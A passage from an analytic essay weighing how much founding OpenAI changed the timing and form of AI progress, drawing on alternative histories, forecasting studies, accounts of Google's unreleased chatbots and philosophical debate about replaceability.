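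Starting a similar lab in December 2016 changes the least. The transformer would appear when the lab was six months old instead of 18. OpenAI spent much of its first 18 months on other things, including video games, so the later lab might produce its first GPT less than a year after OpenAI did. It might fall further behind if DeepMind or Google had already hired the best candidates.

Each version is a different class C in P(E by t | C). Suppose, with invented numbers, that the probability of a free chatbot as capable as ChatGPT by the end of 2024 is 60% if the founders never meet, 70% without the donations, 80% if the researchers stay at Google and 95% if a similar lab starts a year later. If the four versions are equally likely, the average is about 76%, but it obscures the differences between them. Two people could accept all four estimates and still disagree about whether the chatbot was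 inevitable, because they have different versions in mind.

None of the four exactly fits the claim that founding OpenAI was a mistake. A mistake is a choice, so the natural comparison is a history in which the founders meet, could get the money and the researchers, and decide not to go ahead. Several capable people would then be free to do something else about AI, and the result depends heavily on what they choose.

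### When later events undo the change

Reversion happens when later events return a changed history to something like its original course. If OpenAI's founders had missed their dinner and met a month later, history would have almost completely reverted. Inevitabilists rely on reversion whenever they say another lab would have taken OpenAI's place.

A claim that history would have returned to a similar course after a change needs a cause for that return. In one of Lewis's examples, Nixon presses the nuclear button and the signal vanishes from the wire for no reason, so nothing explains why war doesn't follow. Fogel's argument about railroads is better, because canals and wagons already carried freight and could have carried more without them. For AI, falling chip prices and published research could explain why development would have returned to a similar course.

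The speed of the reversion determines how much the change matters. If the lab that starts a year late closes 40% of the remaining gap every year, the gap falls from 12 months to about 7 after one year and to less than 3 after three. If investors and customers instead prefer whoever is ahead, the gap may grow. An inevitabilist should therefore be able to say what closes the gap, and a contingentist what keeps it open.

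If OpenAI had never existed, a lab that grew out of it, such as Anthropic, couldn't simply have taken its place. History can also return only partly to its actual course, if another lab develops a technology by the same date but with different ownership, openness or safety practices.

### A world without several labs and thinkers

David Manheim, who works on AI risk, has written one of the most detailed alternative histories of modern AI, *The Counterfactual Quiet AGI Timeline*. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can do. The history describes a world without DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. In it, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who warned early about the dangers of superintelligence, never talks to Bostrom, Altman or Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind in our world. The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell never start to worry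 about AI.

In this world, Google, Microsoft and several Chinese labs develop language models as dull business software. The first very large ones appear in 2021 as an obscure cloud service. Models don't reach the computing power of GPT-3.5, the family of models behind the first ChatGPT, until 2025. Spending then rises fast, and by 2027 companies have models at the level of a future GPT-6. Few people have thought about safety, and by 2028 humanity is giving up control of its infrastructure. Manheim argues that a slower start could have made later progress faster and more dangerous. He calls this a story and writes that "none of this is evidence", but he thinks it is just as fictional to assume, as people usually do, that fewer AI companies would have meant more time to make AI safe.

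Manheim dates the outcomes, so they are clear enough, but the starting point isn't clear. It removes three labs and changes the views or contacts of several influential people, so nobody can tell how much of the delay comes from losing OpenAI.

The timeline also does poorly on the minimal rewrite, because Manheim adds a change to the chip industry. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. In the story, production problems during the pandemic and pressure from European regulators lead it to license its technology to Intel, Nvidia and others. The absence of DeepMind or OpenAI gives little reason to expect this, but the rapid growth at the end of the story depends partly on the extra chips. One commenter reasonably suggested that the timeline might need more than one point of divergence.

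Manheim's links between cause and outcome are more plausible. He assumes that companies follow commercial incentives. A critic could raise Elster's objection and ask why incentives strong enough to make Google build huge models in 2027 were too weak in 2020. Manheim's answer is that hardware became cheaper and somebody eventually noticed that scaling worked. In his 2026, a model the size of GPT-4 costs a few million dollars instead of a hundred million or more. This fits the idea of a hardware floor, though in our world demand for AI helped pay for better chips, and his world has less of that demand for years.

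Some of the story's numbers are hard to believe. Training datasets begin to grow from trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) toward quintillions over a few months. A quintillion is a million trillion, far more text than people have ever put online. The story's length also makes it less likely. If it had ten steps, each with an 80% chance given the ones before it, the chance that all ten would happen would be about 11%.

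The claim about safety is the easiest to test. Manheim argues in the comments that companies founded by people worried about AI behave very differently from other companies. If he is right, the difference should remain when we compare labs of similar size with similar products. The difference would be weaker evidence for his claim if the worried founders had attracted customers who pay for caution.

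Another commenter thought that a world without Yudkowsky, Bostrom or anyone like them would look much more like ours. They expected that AI would be perhaps six months to a year behind by 2025 and that people would pay less attention to catastrophe. The Turing test, Moore's law and films about robots had already made the idea of thinking machines familiar. Manheim replied that people assume nothing could really have been different, and asked whether Microsoft and Facebook would have focused on language models if they had led the field. He added that solar power had languished for a couple of decades.

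Manheim and the commenter disagree partly because they start from different assumptions. The commenter removed a few thinkers, while Manheim also removed the labs. The solar example shows that people can neglect a technology for a long time, but buyers could use coal and gas instead, so it is weak evidence of how long people would have neglected language models. Manheim's timeline is most useful for showing how a delay and a loss of safety work could occur together, but it gives no good reason to prefer his dates to the commenter's.

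### Knowing how it turned out

People who estimate the chances of an alternative history also have to deal with knowing the real one. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave students a short account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and asked them to estimate the probability of four possible endings. He told one group nothing about the result. He told each of four other groups that a different ending was the true one, and asked them how likely the endings had been given the facts in the account.

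Students who weren't told the ending gave a British victory a probability of about 34%, while those who believed the British had won gave it 57%. The probability of a stalemate with a peace settlement rose from about 12% to 27% among students who thought it had happened. In a further experiment, Fischhoff asked students to answer as if they didn't know the ending, and they still favored the ending they knew. He called the effect "creeping determinism," though most people now call it hindsight bias.

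Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth found something similar with real predictions. Before Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972, they asked students to estimate the chances of various events. Afterwards, when students believed an event had occurred, they tended to remember giving it a higher probability than they had.

Everyone who judges OpenAI today knows that large language models worked and that ChatGPT succeeded. Hindsight bias probably makes both outcomes seem more likely than they were in 2015, which favors the view that they were inevitable. Hindsight bias can also favor the opposite view, that they depended on OpenAI, because the path through OpenAI is the one that happened and can seem like the only one possible.

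Imagining alternatives in detail reduces hindsight bias but can introduce another error. In *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (2001), Tetlock and the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow asked experts to estimate how likely peaceful and more violent endings were at successive points in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Some experts first "unpacked" the violent endings into more specific possibilities, such as conventional or nuclear war and few or many deaths. These experts considered violent endings more likely, and for longer into the crisis, than experts who judged those endings as a group.

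The higher estimates were not necessarily better. After unpacking, experts' probabilities for all the possible endings could add up to more than 100%, so some of them had to be too high. Experts who were more open to complicated explanations resisted counterfactuals less, but they were also more prone to this error.

A simpler experiment by Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler in 1994 shows how large the effect can be. On average, students put the share of American deaths from natural causes at 58%. When others estimated the shares for heart disease, cancer and all other natural causes separately, their answers added up to 73%, although both questions covered the same deaths.

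Manheim's timeline unpacks an alternative history at length. After reading about telecom scandals, hospital software and chip licenses, a reader may find a world without OpenAI easier to believe in, although every added detail makes the exact story less likely. A reader who has seen only the real history is likely to make the opposite mistake and underestimate how likely such a world was. One precaution is to write down probabilities before reading a scenario, unpack the inevitabilist's outcomes as thoroughly as the contingentist's, and check that the probabilities add up to 100%.

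### Forecasts can be scored

No one can ever check an estimate about a world without OpenAI, but forecasts can be checked once their date arrives. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened and found that almost everyone had expected slower progress. Superforecasters (people with excellent records on geopolitical questions) and the general public were the furthest off. AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

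| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
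| When AI solves a problem of the difficulty of the Millennium Prize problems | About 2054 (median of more than 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024) | September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts in the table were higher than most people's but still much too low. He gave AI a 7% chance of solving such a mathematics problem by December 2027. He thinks his main mistake was assuming that progress, which sped up in 2024, would partly return to its earlier trend. Forecasters did better on the wider economy, where most, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on output or employment by now.

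The misses all come from the same 18 months and largely reflect one unexpectedly fast trend, so they are closer to one big surprise than to four independent ones. They show that AI was hard to predict, not that it was contingent. But they are a good reason to distrust narrow estimates of OpenAI's effect. Experts who followed the field closely misjudged the next 18 months by a wide margin, so anyone who claims to know within a few months when Google would have built GPT-3 is probably overconfident.

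A good forecasting record doesn't transfer directly to counterfactuals either. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) distinguishes conditional forecasts, of what to expect if something happens, from causal forecasts, of what difference it makes. Suppose the economy tends to be bad after Democrats win elections. They may have won because it was already bad, so the pattern doesn't show that electing them does any harm. Similarly, a forecaster might correctly predict slow AI progress in worlds where nobody funds a lab like OpenAI. But progress might be slow there because investors have little interest in AI. Using the forecast to judge how much the lab mattered would be back-tracking, and a perfect score on conditional questions wouldn't reveal the mistake.

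The Forecasting Research Institute has found that researchers can score causal forecasts in *Freeciv*, a strategy game about building civilizations. Researchers can load a saved game and play it forward many times, with and without a single change, to see the range of outcomes in each case. AI forecasters can then predict the difference the change makes, and researchers can check their predictions against the results. Even an excellent score would only partly carry over to questions about OpenAI. Alexander reports that AI forecasters now match or beat the best people on traditional questions, but that both have kept underestimating progress in AI itself. Earlier in the summer of 2026, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year.

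## What can be said about a world without OpenAI

Nobody can check claims about a world without OpenAI, but many people close to the events have made them. Most of these people work for companies that gain from a particular answer. Writers on AI safety forums usually have less money at stake. Their estimates of how much sooner AI will arrive because of their community's influence range from under four years to more than a decade.

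### What Musk, Hassabis and the forums have claimed

Musk told *The Economist* in July 2026 that he had backed OpenAI to offset Google's near-total control of AI, but that the plan had sped up the race instead. According to The News International, he cited Anthropic, which split off from OpenAI and became one of the leaders. Musk is far from neutral, since he founded a competitor, xAI, and sought $150 billion in damages from OpenAI, Altman, Microsoft and others. A jury found in May that he had sued too late, and he plans to appeal. Admitting that his own plan backfired makes him a little more believable, but the lawsuit also gives him a reason to describe OpenAI as a good idea that other people ruined.

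Musk said in the same interview that superintelligent AI is now inevitable and that nobody can stop or slow it, according to Advanced Television's *Musk* (2026). The two remarks are compatible, because a single lab could have affected the timing when few organizations were trying to build such AI, but could make little difference once dozens were. Musk apparently didn't say how much founding OpenAI changed the timing.

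Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, gives OpenAI less credit. *赛博义父Tibo爆料：谷歌早一年就做出了ChatGPT，硬是没敢发！* (Jay, 2026) reports that he said in a biography that OpenAI made no disruptive innovation. In his view, many people already saw how powerful language models were, and Altman was bold enough to release one without regard for safety. The Times of India's *Google AI CEO Demis Hassabi on how ChatGPT 'launch' in November 2022* reports him saying that every major lab had equivalent systems by then. But he also said the launch set off a "ferocious commercial pressure race" that nobody, including OpenAI, was prepared for. So he thinks OpenAI affected the competition far more than the invention. Both opinions are convenient for him, because his lab had a chatbot and didn't release it.

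The forum estimates come from two discussions in 2023. The first followed *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*, a post about closing a Berkeley office for people who worked on catastrophic risks. The post argued that the AI safety community and related groups had played a substantial role in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and so had a "quite large" effect on when AGI arrives. One reader, who understood from an earlier conversation that this meant more than a decade rather than 6 to 48 months, doubted that the effect could be so large. The second discussion followed *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety*, in which the AI researcher Andrew Critch argued that people vilified OpenAI too much.

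| Missing from history | What comes later | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| The safety community's influence | AGI | Less than 4 years, even if serious work on AGI began 10 years later |
| The safety community's influence | AGI | About 5 years on average |
| The safety community's influence | AGI | More than 10 years, with a probability of only about 3% |
| The safety community's influence | AGI | 10 to 40 years (one reader's impression of what others believed) |
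| OpenAI | A system like ChatGPT | 3 to 7 years |
| OpenAI's public releases | Releases by Google and others | About 6 months |

Some of the spread arises because the estimates answer different questions. Some imagine removing a whole community, which is a much larger change than removing one company, and some concern a chatbot rather than AGI. But the first four rows answer the same question and still range from under 4 years to 40. The people who gave those answers had read much of the same material and were arguing with one another, which should have made their answers more similar, so the known facts seem to rule out very little.

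The estimates may also vary because little work went into them. The writer who guessed 3 to 7 years called it "just my eyeballing" and asked for better-informed estimates. Averaging such guesses would produce a more precise number without adding information, and it wouldn't remove hindsight bias, since everyone was writing after ChatGPT had succeeded.

### Five claims inside one verdict

"OpenAI sped up AI" combines at least five claims:

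1. Large language models came earlier (when).
2. The public got to use them earlier (when, and partly form).
3. Investment and rivalry rose (when and form).
4. Advanced AI itself will come earlier (when).
5. Safety researchers gained or lost time to prepare (when, and partly form).

None of these is about whether the technology would have come at all, which hardly anyone in these discussions doubts.

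The strongest evidence for the first claim is how early OpenAI spent heavily on scale, especially on GPT-3. The writer who guessed 3 to 7 years thought that few organizations could have scaled up GPT-2 or invested in training with human feedback, and that even fewer would have tried soon. The point about human feedback is doubtful, because OpenAI developed that training method with researchers at DeepMind.

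The best rival explanation is that Google was already heading the same way. In *Jeff Dean & Noam Shazeer*, Patel interviewed two of Google's most influential engineers. Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer, recalled thinking that predicting the next word was the best problem in the world, because it is simple to state and the web supplies almost unlimited training text. Dean, Google's chief scientist, described an early project that trained a network on 10 million frames from YouTube videos. The network was probably 50 times bigger than any earlier one, and its results persuaded him to keep scaling up.

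Google therefore had people who believed in language models and people who believed in scale, but it didn't build GPT-3. One possible reason, based on the interview, is how computing power was shared at Google Brain, the research group where both men worked. Shazeer said that everyone got one credit of it, which they could pool. He liked that this encouraged people to drop ideas that weren't working, but it probably also made a single huge training run harder to arrange. Shazeer thought the ideas behind the transformer were already circulating, but added that "in some sense, you need some group to go do it." The same seems true of GPT-3. OpenAI very probably made large language models arrive sooner, but the evidence doesn't show by how much.

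### LMChat, a chatbot that Google didn't release

More specific evidence for the claim about public release comes from Thibault Sottiaux, who leads work on OpenAI's programming tool Codex. On August 2, 2026, he wrote on X that DeepMind had built something very like ChatGPT a year before ChatGPT came out. IT之家's *谷歌曾比ChatGPT早一年做出AI聊天机器人？* (2026) and Jay's article both rely on this statement.

As Jay tells it, an engineer at another AI company had recalled an old interview in which Dean said that Google had an internal chatbot before ChatGPT but saw no advantage in it over Google search. Sottiaux, who had joined Google in 2015 and moved to OpenAI in 2024, replied that the project was real, that it was first called LMChat, and that he had been on the team. He wrote that Google was too nervous to release it, and that DeepMind was not allowed to launch products that might disrupt Google's business.

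Dean's account, in the interview with Patel, differs in an important detail. He named the chatbot as Meena and said that Google employees enjoyed talking to it over lunch during the pandemic lockdowns. Google judged it as a search engine, which should ideally be right every time, and by that standard it made too many things up. It could also say offensive things. Dean admitted that Google hadn't quite appreciated how useful a chatbot could be for tasks nobody would give a search engine, such as drafting a note to a vet.

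Meena and LMChat were probably different systems, since Meena began as a side project of Daniel De Freitas, an engineer at Google, and LMChat belonged to DeepMind. If they were, Sottiaux was mistaken about which chatbot Dean meant, but the evidence that others could build one is stronger, because two teams had done it. Sottiaux's date is plausible. DeepMind's December 2021 paper on Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, included sample conversations with it. LMChat's quality is much less certain, because the comparison with ChatGPT comes from one team member's memory almost five years later and no public test supports it.

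Sottiaux's and Dean's accounts are more credible together than separately, because each man says something he has little to gain from saying. Sottiaux, who works for OpenAI, says that Google had the technology first, and Dean, who works for Google, admits that his company misjudged what the technology was for. Each is less reliable on the point the other concedes, since Sottiaux's account makes OpenAI look courageous and Dean's makes Google look inventive.

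LMChat is good evidence that by late 2021 the invention no longer depended on OpenAI. It is weaker evidence about the four histories in which OpenAI was not founded in 2015, because LMChat's makers could learn from GPT-3's success. Meena is better evidence about those histories. According to Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, De Freitas started it around 2018, before GPT-2 came out. But OpenAI may have influenced Meena's later development, since Meena's team asked for a limited release like GPT-2's. Google's leaders refused because the chatbot didn't meet the company's principles on safety and fairness.

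How long Google would have waited without ChatGPT depends on why it was waiting. Better models would have reduced the obstacle if the main problem was accuracy or safety, as Dean says, but might have made Google more reluctant if it was the threat to search, as Sottiaux says. Fox Business reported evidence of both motives, citing current and former employees who said that executives worried about the company's reputation and about search advertising, which brought in most of Alphabet's revenue of nearly $283 billion in 2022.

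Google did consider releasing a version of LaMDA, Meena's successor, in May 2022, according to Blake Lemoine, a former engineer there. He says the company decided against it after he caused a controversy by claiming that the chatbot was sentient. That August, Google began letting small groups of people try LaMDA in a test app. Free Press Journal's *Google Created ChatGPT-Like Tech First But Held Back, Says Sundar Pichai* (2026) reports that Google's chief executive also attributes the delay to quality and safety. But Big Technology's *Why Google Never Shipped Its ChatGPT Predecessor* describes Gaurav Nemade, a former product manager on the chatbot, as convinced that Google would have held the technology back if OpenAI hadn't pushed it to act. Nemade worked on the chatbot only until 2020, so he didn't see the later attempts from the inside.

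Google's hesitation also drove out people who then tried to release chatbots themselves. De Freitas and Shazeer left in late 2021 and founded Character, which opened a test version of its role-playing chatbots to the public in September 2022, more than two months before ChatGPT. ITPro's *LaMDA was ChatGPT before ChatGPT* quotes Mustafa Suleyman, now head of AI at Microsoft, on his time at Google: "We were desperate to try and ship it." He left to co-found Inflection, which started several months before ChatGPT's launch and released its own model after it.

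These startups are the best reason to doubt that the public would have waited many years for a chatbot. They are weaker evidence that the chatbot would have been free and general-purpose, or that it would have become famous. Jay compares Google with Xerox, whose researchers developed the graphical computer interface in the 1970s while its managers were thinking about toner and paper. Apple brought that interface to a mass market with the Macintosh in 1984. The comparison supports both sides, because another company adopted the idea, but only after about a decade.

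### Investment and rivalry

The third claim is the best documented in contemporary records. Slashdot's *Google Execs Warn Company's Reputation Could Suffer If It Moves Too Fast* reports that Dean told Google's staff in December 2022 that wrong answers were a much bigger "reputational risk" for Google than for a small startup, so it was moving more conservatively. But Google had already begun to change course. Search Engine Land reports that Google declared a "code red" shortly after ChatGPT's launch and sought help from its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin. CNBC saw internal documents about tests of a chatbot called "Apprentice Bard", and Fortune (2023) cites a memo telling an AI team to "prioritize working on a response to ChatGPT."

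Google announced Bard on February 6, 2023, less than ten weeks after ChatGPT came out and one day before Microsoft was due to present a version of its search engine built on OpenAI's technology. Google told Fox Business that because of the excitement, it wanted testers to have Bard even if it wasn't perfect. Using those ten weeks as the runner-up gap would be very misleading, because Google was responding to OpenAI.

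A rival explanation is that any successful chatbot would have had the same effect. One reader of Critch's post thought that hype and funding were inevitable once AI research reached a certain point. If so, OpenAI brought the surge in investment forward only by the time the next company would have needed to produce a successful chatbot. Google's code red was a response to ChatGPT, but a different chatbot might have led to a similar code red in 2024.

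However, somebody had to provide the demonstration. When Patel asked whether Google regretted publishing the transformer, Shazeer answered that Google had probably needed to see the size of the opportunity, which often shows in what other companies are doing. *Where did/does Lightcone get the money to run?* guesses more specifically that research on training with human feedback removed an obstacle to selling language models and so greatly increased investment. This would be uncomfortable for people who developed the method to make AI safer. But DeepMind used it too, so someone would probably have removed the obstacle without OpenAI.

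OpenAI had more effect on the form of the rivalry than on the amount of money invested in AI. Musk's point about Anthropic is strongest when applied to the form of the rivalry. Without OpenAI and Anthropic, investors might have put just as much money into AI a little later, but Google might have faced fewer independent labs at the frontier.

### Whether advanced AI itself will come sooner

Getting chatbots earlier doesn't necessarily mean getting AGI earlier. A commenter on *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* described two deliberately oversimplified worlds. In the first, only the price of computing power matters, and AGI arrives when that price falls far enough. OpenAI's work then brings forward GPT-3 and GPT-4 but doesn't change the date of AGI. In the second, only ideas matter, and the world has to find them roughly in sequence, so finding one early brings every later one forward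 too. The commenter thought the real world was closer to the second and concluded that OpenAI had done more harm than good.

Dean's experience gives this view some support. He told Patel that improvements from one generation of models to the next come as much from better algorithms and training data as from hardware and scale, and perhaps more. But ideas and hardware are hard to separate. Shazeer said in the same interview that algorithms seem to follow the hardware, and that deep learning took off roughly because arithmetic came to take far fewer resources than moving data. If cheaper chips make the next idea easier to find, a lab that finds it early gains less time than the second model implies.

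The strongest rival explanation, which underlies Manheim's alternative history, is that a late start would have led to faster progress afterwards. One reader of *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* argued that video games and other industries would have kept improving chips, so researchers who started late would have made the easy discoveries quickly on much better hardware. The reader therefore expected that even a ten-year head start would bring AGI forward by less than four years.

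Suppose AI research in our world takes 20 years to get from its first serious push to AGI. If the other world started 10 years later but reached AGI only 4 years later, it would have to do the same work in 14 years. That is easy to believe if the work is mostly trying things that cheap hardware has made possible. It is harder to believe if each discovery depends on the one before, as the reader acknowledged. Nobody yet knows the date of AGI, so the two explanations can't be tested against it, and the claim of a 4-year delay is much less secure than the claim that language models came earlier.

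### Time to prepare

People who worry about AI often treat the years before AGI as a resource that OpenAI used up. The commenter who guessed 3 to 7 years counted them as time lost for research on alignment, which means getting AI to do what people want. Some of that research has to happen in sequence, so adding people later can't fully make up for the lost years.

Another commenter on Critch's post replied that most alignment research done before anyone understood language models would have been a dead end. Older writing tended to assume that an AGI's mind would resemble a computer program. In one well-known thought experiment, the Outcome Pump, a machine brings about whatever outcome someone specifies, by any route, however harmful. The commenter thought a machine driven by something like a language model would probably do the job properly. A third participant concluded that the useful period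 starts when researchers can make real technical progress, not when they first notice the problem. OpenAI may have brought both AGI and the start of this period closer.

A little algebra makes the disagreement clearer. Let *a* be the number of years by which OpenAI brought language models forward, and *b* the number of years by which it brought AGI forward. Let *w* be the value of a year of safety research before language models, compared with a year after them. OpenAI removed *a* years of the earlier kind, worth *wa*, and changed the time between language models and AGI by *a* − *b*. The total change in useful preparation is therefore

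(1 − w)a − b.

The table shows the result if language models came four years earlier. All the numbers are invented.

| | Earlier research was worthless (w = 0) | Half as useful (w = 0.5) | Just as useful (w = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI's date is unchanged (b = 0) | 4 years gained | 2 years gained | No change |
| AGI comes 2 years earlier (b = 2) | 2 years gained | No change | 2 years lost |
| AGI comes 4 years earlier (b = 4) | No change | 2 years lost | 4 years lost |

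The participant who summarized the argument guessed that language models arrive a fairly predictable time before AGI, because they are impressive and practical enough to drive its development. If so, we are in the bottom row, where OpenAI can't have gained any preparation time. The result would be even worse if ChatGPT's success sped up later research so much that *b* was larger than *a*. Claiming a gain requires believing both that the gap between language models and AGI can stretch and that the earlier research was worth fairly little.

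The invention and its public release also affect preparation differently. One critic pointed out that safety researchers were already doing good work on OpenAI's earlier models before ChatGPT, and that their work didn't change much afterwards. For those researchers, ChatGPT's release brought more competition and little new access. The public and governments learned much more from it. Critch thought OpenAI had reduced the risk from AI on balance, mainly because its products were useful enough for people to take seriously, and their flaws showed what could go wrong.

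The rival explanation is that people would have become alarmed anyway when some other company released a capable chatbot, with about as much time left before AGI. The reply in the same discussion was that the pace mattered, since ChatGPT, Microsoft's chatbot and GPT-4 appeared within four months, and a slower series of products might not have alarmed anyone. This is plausible, but it means the benefit from OpenAI came partly from the rush that its critics object to.

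The kind of lab that led the field also matters. The commenter who blamed OpenAI for 3 to 7 lost years still rated it better than about 90% of the companies that might have taken its place, partly because of its charter and its willingness to publish its thinking about catastrophic risks. They did not think this made up for the lost years. Someone who shared this opinion of OpenAI's character but thought the delay would have been six months could easily reach the opposite verdict.

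## The argument that someone else will build it anyway

If a worse company would have taken OpenAI's place, founding OpenAI may have been right even if the technology is dangerous. The founders reasoned roughly this way in 2015. The argument has four steps:

1. If we don't build the technology, others will.
2. So our building it changes little.
3. People may do things that hardly change the outcome.
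4. So we may build it.

A bolder version adds that we would build the technology more safely than the others would, and that people should do whatever leads to the best outcome. It concludes that we *should* build it.

Whether others will build it and whether we would be more careful are factual questions. Evidence on them, such as evidence about Google's chatbots, can't settle the moral question of what people may or should do. Someone can believe that OpenAI was entirely replaceable and still think it was wrong to found it.

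The second step also doesn't follow from the first, because "others will" doesn't specify when or in what form. A large language model by 2030 was probably inevitable even without OpenAI, but it could have come years later and from a company that behaved differently. Building it changes little only if the delay would have been short and the form similar, and the evidence for both is much weaker than the evidence that someone else would have built one.

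### The chemist and his replacement

Philosophers examined the moral side of the argument in the 1970s, using weapons research as their example. Bernard Williams (1973), in *Utilitarianism: For and Against*, imagined George, an unemployed chemist with poor health and small children. An older colleague can get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. If George refuses, the job will go to a man without such scruples, who will probably pursue the research more zealously.

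Utilitarians judge actions by their effect on everyone's well-being, which implies that George should take the job. Williams thought this was the wrong answer, and he objected to what he called negative responsibility, the idea that we are as responsible for what we fail to prevent as for what we do. George has built part of his life around opposing these weapons. In Williams's view, asking him to drop that commitment because another man's plans have changed the calculation is an attack on his integrity.

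Williams didn't think people should always refuse. In his other example, soldiers are about to shoot twenty prisoners, and the soldiers' captain offers to free nineteen if a visitor named Jim kills one himself. Williams thought Jim should probably accept, but he didn't think this was obvious. If Jim refused and the captain said he now had no alternative but to kill them all, though, the captain would be lying. A lab makes a similar excuse when it says its rivals leave it no choice but to build, because it could stop, even if stopping would ruin its business.

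In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), Jonathan Glover took the utilitarian side but thought that a weapons scientist who uses the argument usually overlooks some consequences. The scientist could look for more useful research instead, which the other applicants might not do. A scientist who refuses on principle makes weapons work slightly less respectable and can campaign against it without looking hypocritical. Someone who takes the job intending to work slowly has to keep lying, and the habit may spread to the rest of their life.

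Glover admitted that these side effects might not outweigh the salary for a scientist with a large family, little influence and almost no chance of other work. The side effects would be much larger for famous founders. Williams set aside the danger that George's example would encourage others because George's role wasn't public enough, but Musk and Altman announced their lab publicly and may have made it more respectable to try to build human-level AI.

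Glover also criticized the idea of keeping one's hands clean, which he called the Solzhenitsyn principle after the Russian novelist's vow that lies might rule the world, but not through him. Keeping one's hands clean may harm other people. Glover denied that we lose our integrity whenever we overrule a moral feeling. Someone might be revolted by experiments on animals, think about what medicine gains from them, and decide the first reaction was exaggerated. This is a fair point about first reactions, but George's opposition to weapons is a settled commitment.

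Glover also considered the objection that it would be disastrous if everyone judged such cases by subtle calculations, because most people are too careless or selfish to do it well. He answered that people are not as dim as this suggests, and that the damage would partly correct itself as people noticed it. His more important reply was that a consequentialist can consistently keep the reasoning secret when spreading it would do harm. Companies that use the argument in public to recruit engineers can't keep it secret. *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of lecture notes from Pomona College, raises an objection about fairness. Glover saw nothing unfair in failing to do one's part if nobody else has to work harder as a result, but people who care about fairness may still think it is wrong. They could object to a lab that kept building while its rivals held back, even if the lab didn't change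 the date at all.

### Replaceable workers

MacAskill (2014), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, applied similar reasoning to ordinary jobs. If a charity worker saves ten lives a week and her replacement would have saved nine, her taking the job saves only one extra life a week. If she instead takes a well-paid job and donates most of her salary, nearly all the good her donations do is additional, because whoever would otherwise have had that job would probably have given little.

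MacAskill extended this to some controversial jobs, such as engineering for a petrochemical company. If the engineer causes no more pollution than her replacement would have, nobody is worse off, and the people she donates to are better off. One of his examples is Oskar Schindler, who deliberately ran his munitions factories less efficiently than a replacement would have and spent the profits saving 1,200 Jews. Another is Friedrich Engels, who hated working for a capitalist firm but used his pay to support Karl Marx.

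MacAskill granted, for the sake of argument, that Williams was right about George, but answered that many people have no deep commitment against a controversial job, and that others have such a commitment only because they haven't seen how the job could serve their deeper aims. He excluded what he called reprehensible careers, such as working as a hit man. He also accepted that people might burn out, or adopt their colleagues' values and keep the money.

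An engineer at a frontier lab could use this argument if someone equally good would otherwise take the job and do at least as much harm. The argument helps rare specialists much less, since the people who contribute most to a lab are usually the hardest to replace. It is also a poor defense of founding a lab, because the engineer fills a job that would exist anyway, whereas OpenAI's founders added a new competitor while the existing ones kept working.

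Even for ordinary jobs, comparing a worker with one replacement is too simple. *Which ethical careers make a difference?* (Todd, 2012) calls this problem the Iteration Effect. If a lab's second choice comes from a university, the university has to hire someone too, perhaps from a company, and so on. The full effect of taking the job includes every step in the chain, and for a safety researcher, a later step could matter more than the first.

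80,000 Hours helped popularize the replaceability argument but partly retreated from it in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015). It warned against confidently dismissing a job's impact on grounds of replaceability without a much more detailed analysis, like the one it had done for doctors. It suggested that applicants ask what an employer would do if it couldn't hire them. If a lab says it would leave the post empty for a year, the applicant isn't very replaceable.

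### Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI

Donors can be replaceable too. In March 2017 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended giving OpenAI $30 million over three years. Its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and oversee safety and governance with one other member. Some people who think OpenAI has done more harm than good therefore hold Open Philanthropy partly responsible.

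In a forum discussion titled *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat?*, one reply called it a misunderstanding to think that OpenAI might not have existed without the grant. OpenAI was already 15 months old. According to the reply, Altman's attitude was that Open Philanthropy was welcome to join but that declining would be no problem.

This is a convincing answer about whether OpenAI would have existed, but a critic asked whether it would have succeeded before its money ran out. The critic compared research to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing a spectacular result. If OpenAI had $100 million from other donors, the $30 million grant would raise its chance of at least one such result from 63% to 73%. If it could draw on the full $1 billion its donors had committed, its chance would already be above 99.99%, and the grant would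 add almost nothing. The roughly $130 million that OpenAI received in donations is closer to the first case, although its donors might have given more if it had run short.

A former board member of another AI lab replied that, in their experience, investors back a good story and smaller signs of progress rather than waiting for one spectacular result. On this view, OpenAI would have raised money and created its for-profit arm sooner without the grant. The grant might then have affected OpenAI's structure more than its progress, by letting it stay a pure non-profit for longer.

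Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued that Open Philanthropy's grant gave OpenAI an endorsement rather than a meaningful amount of money. By Hoffman's count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. The endorsement could be harder to replace than the money, because few funders were known for worrying about AI. Showing that it mattered would require finding researchers or donors who joined OpenAI because of it.

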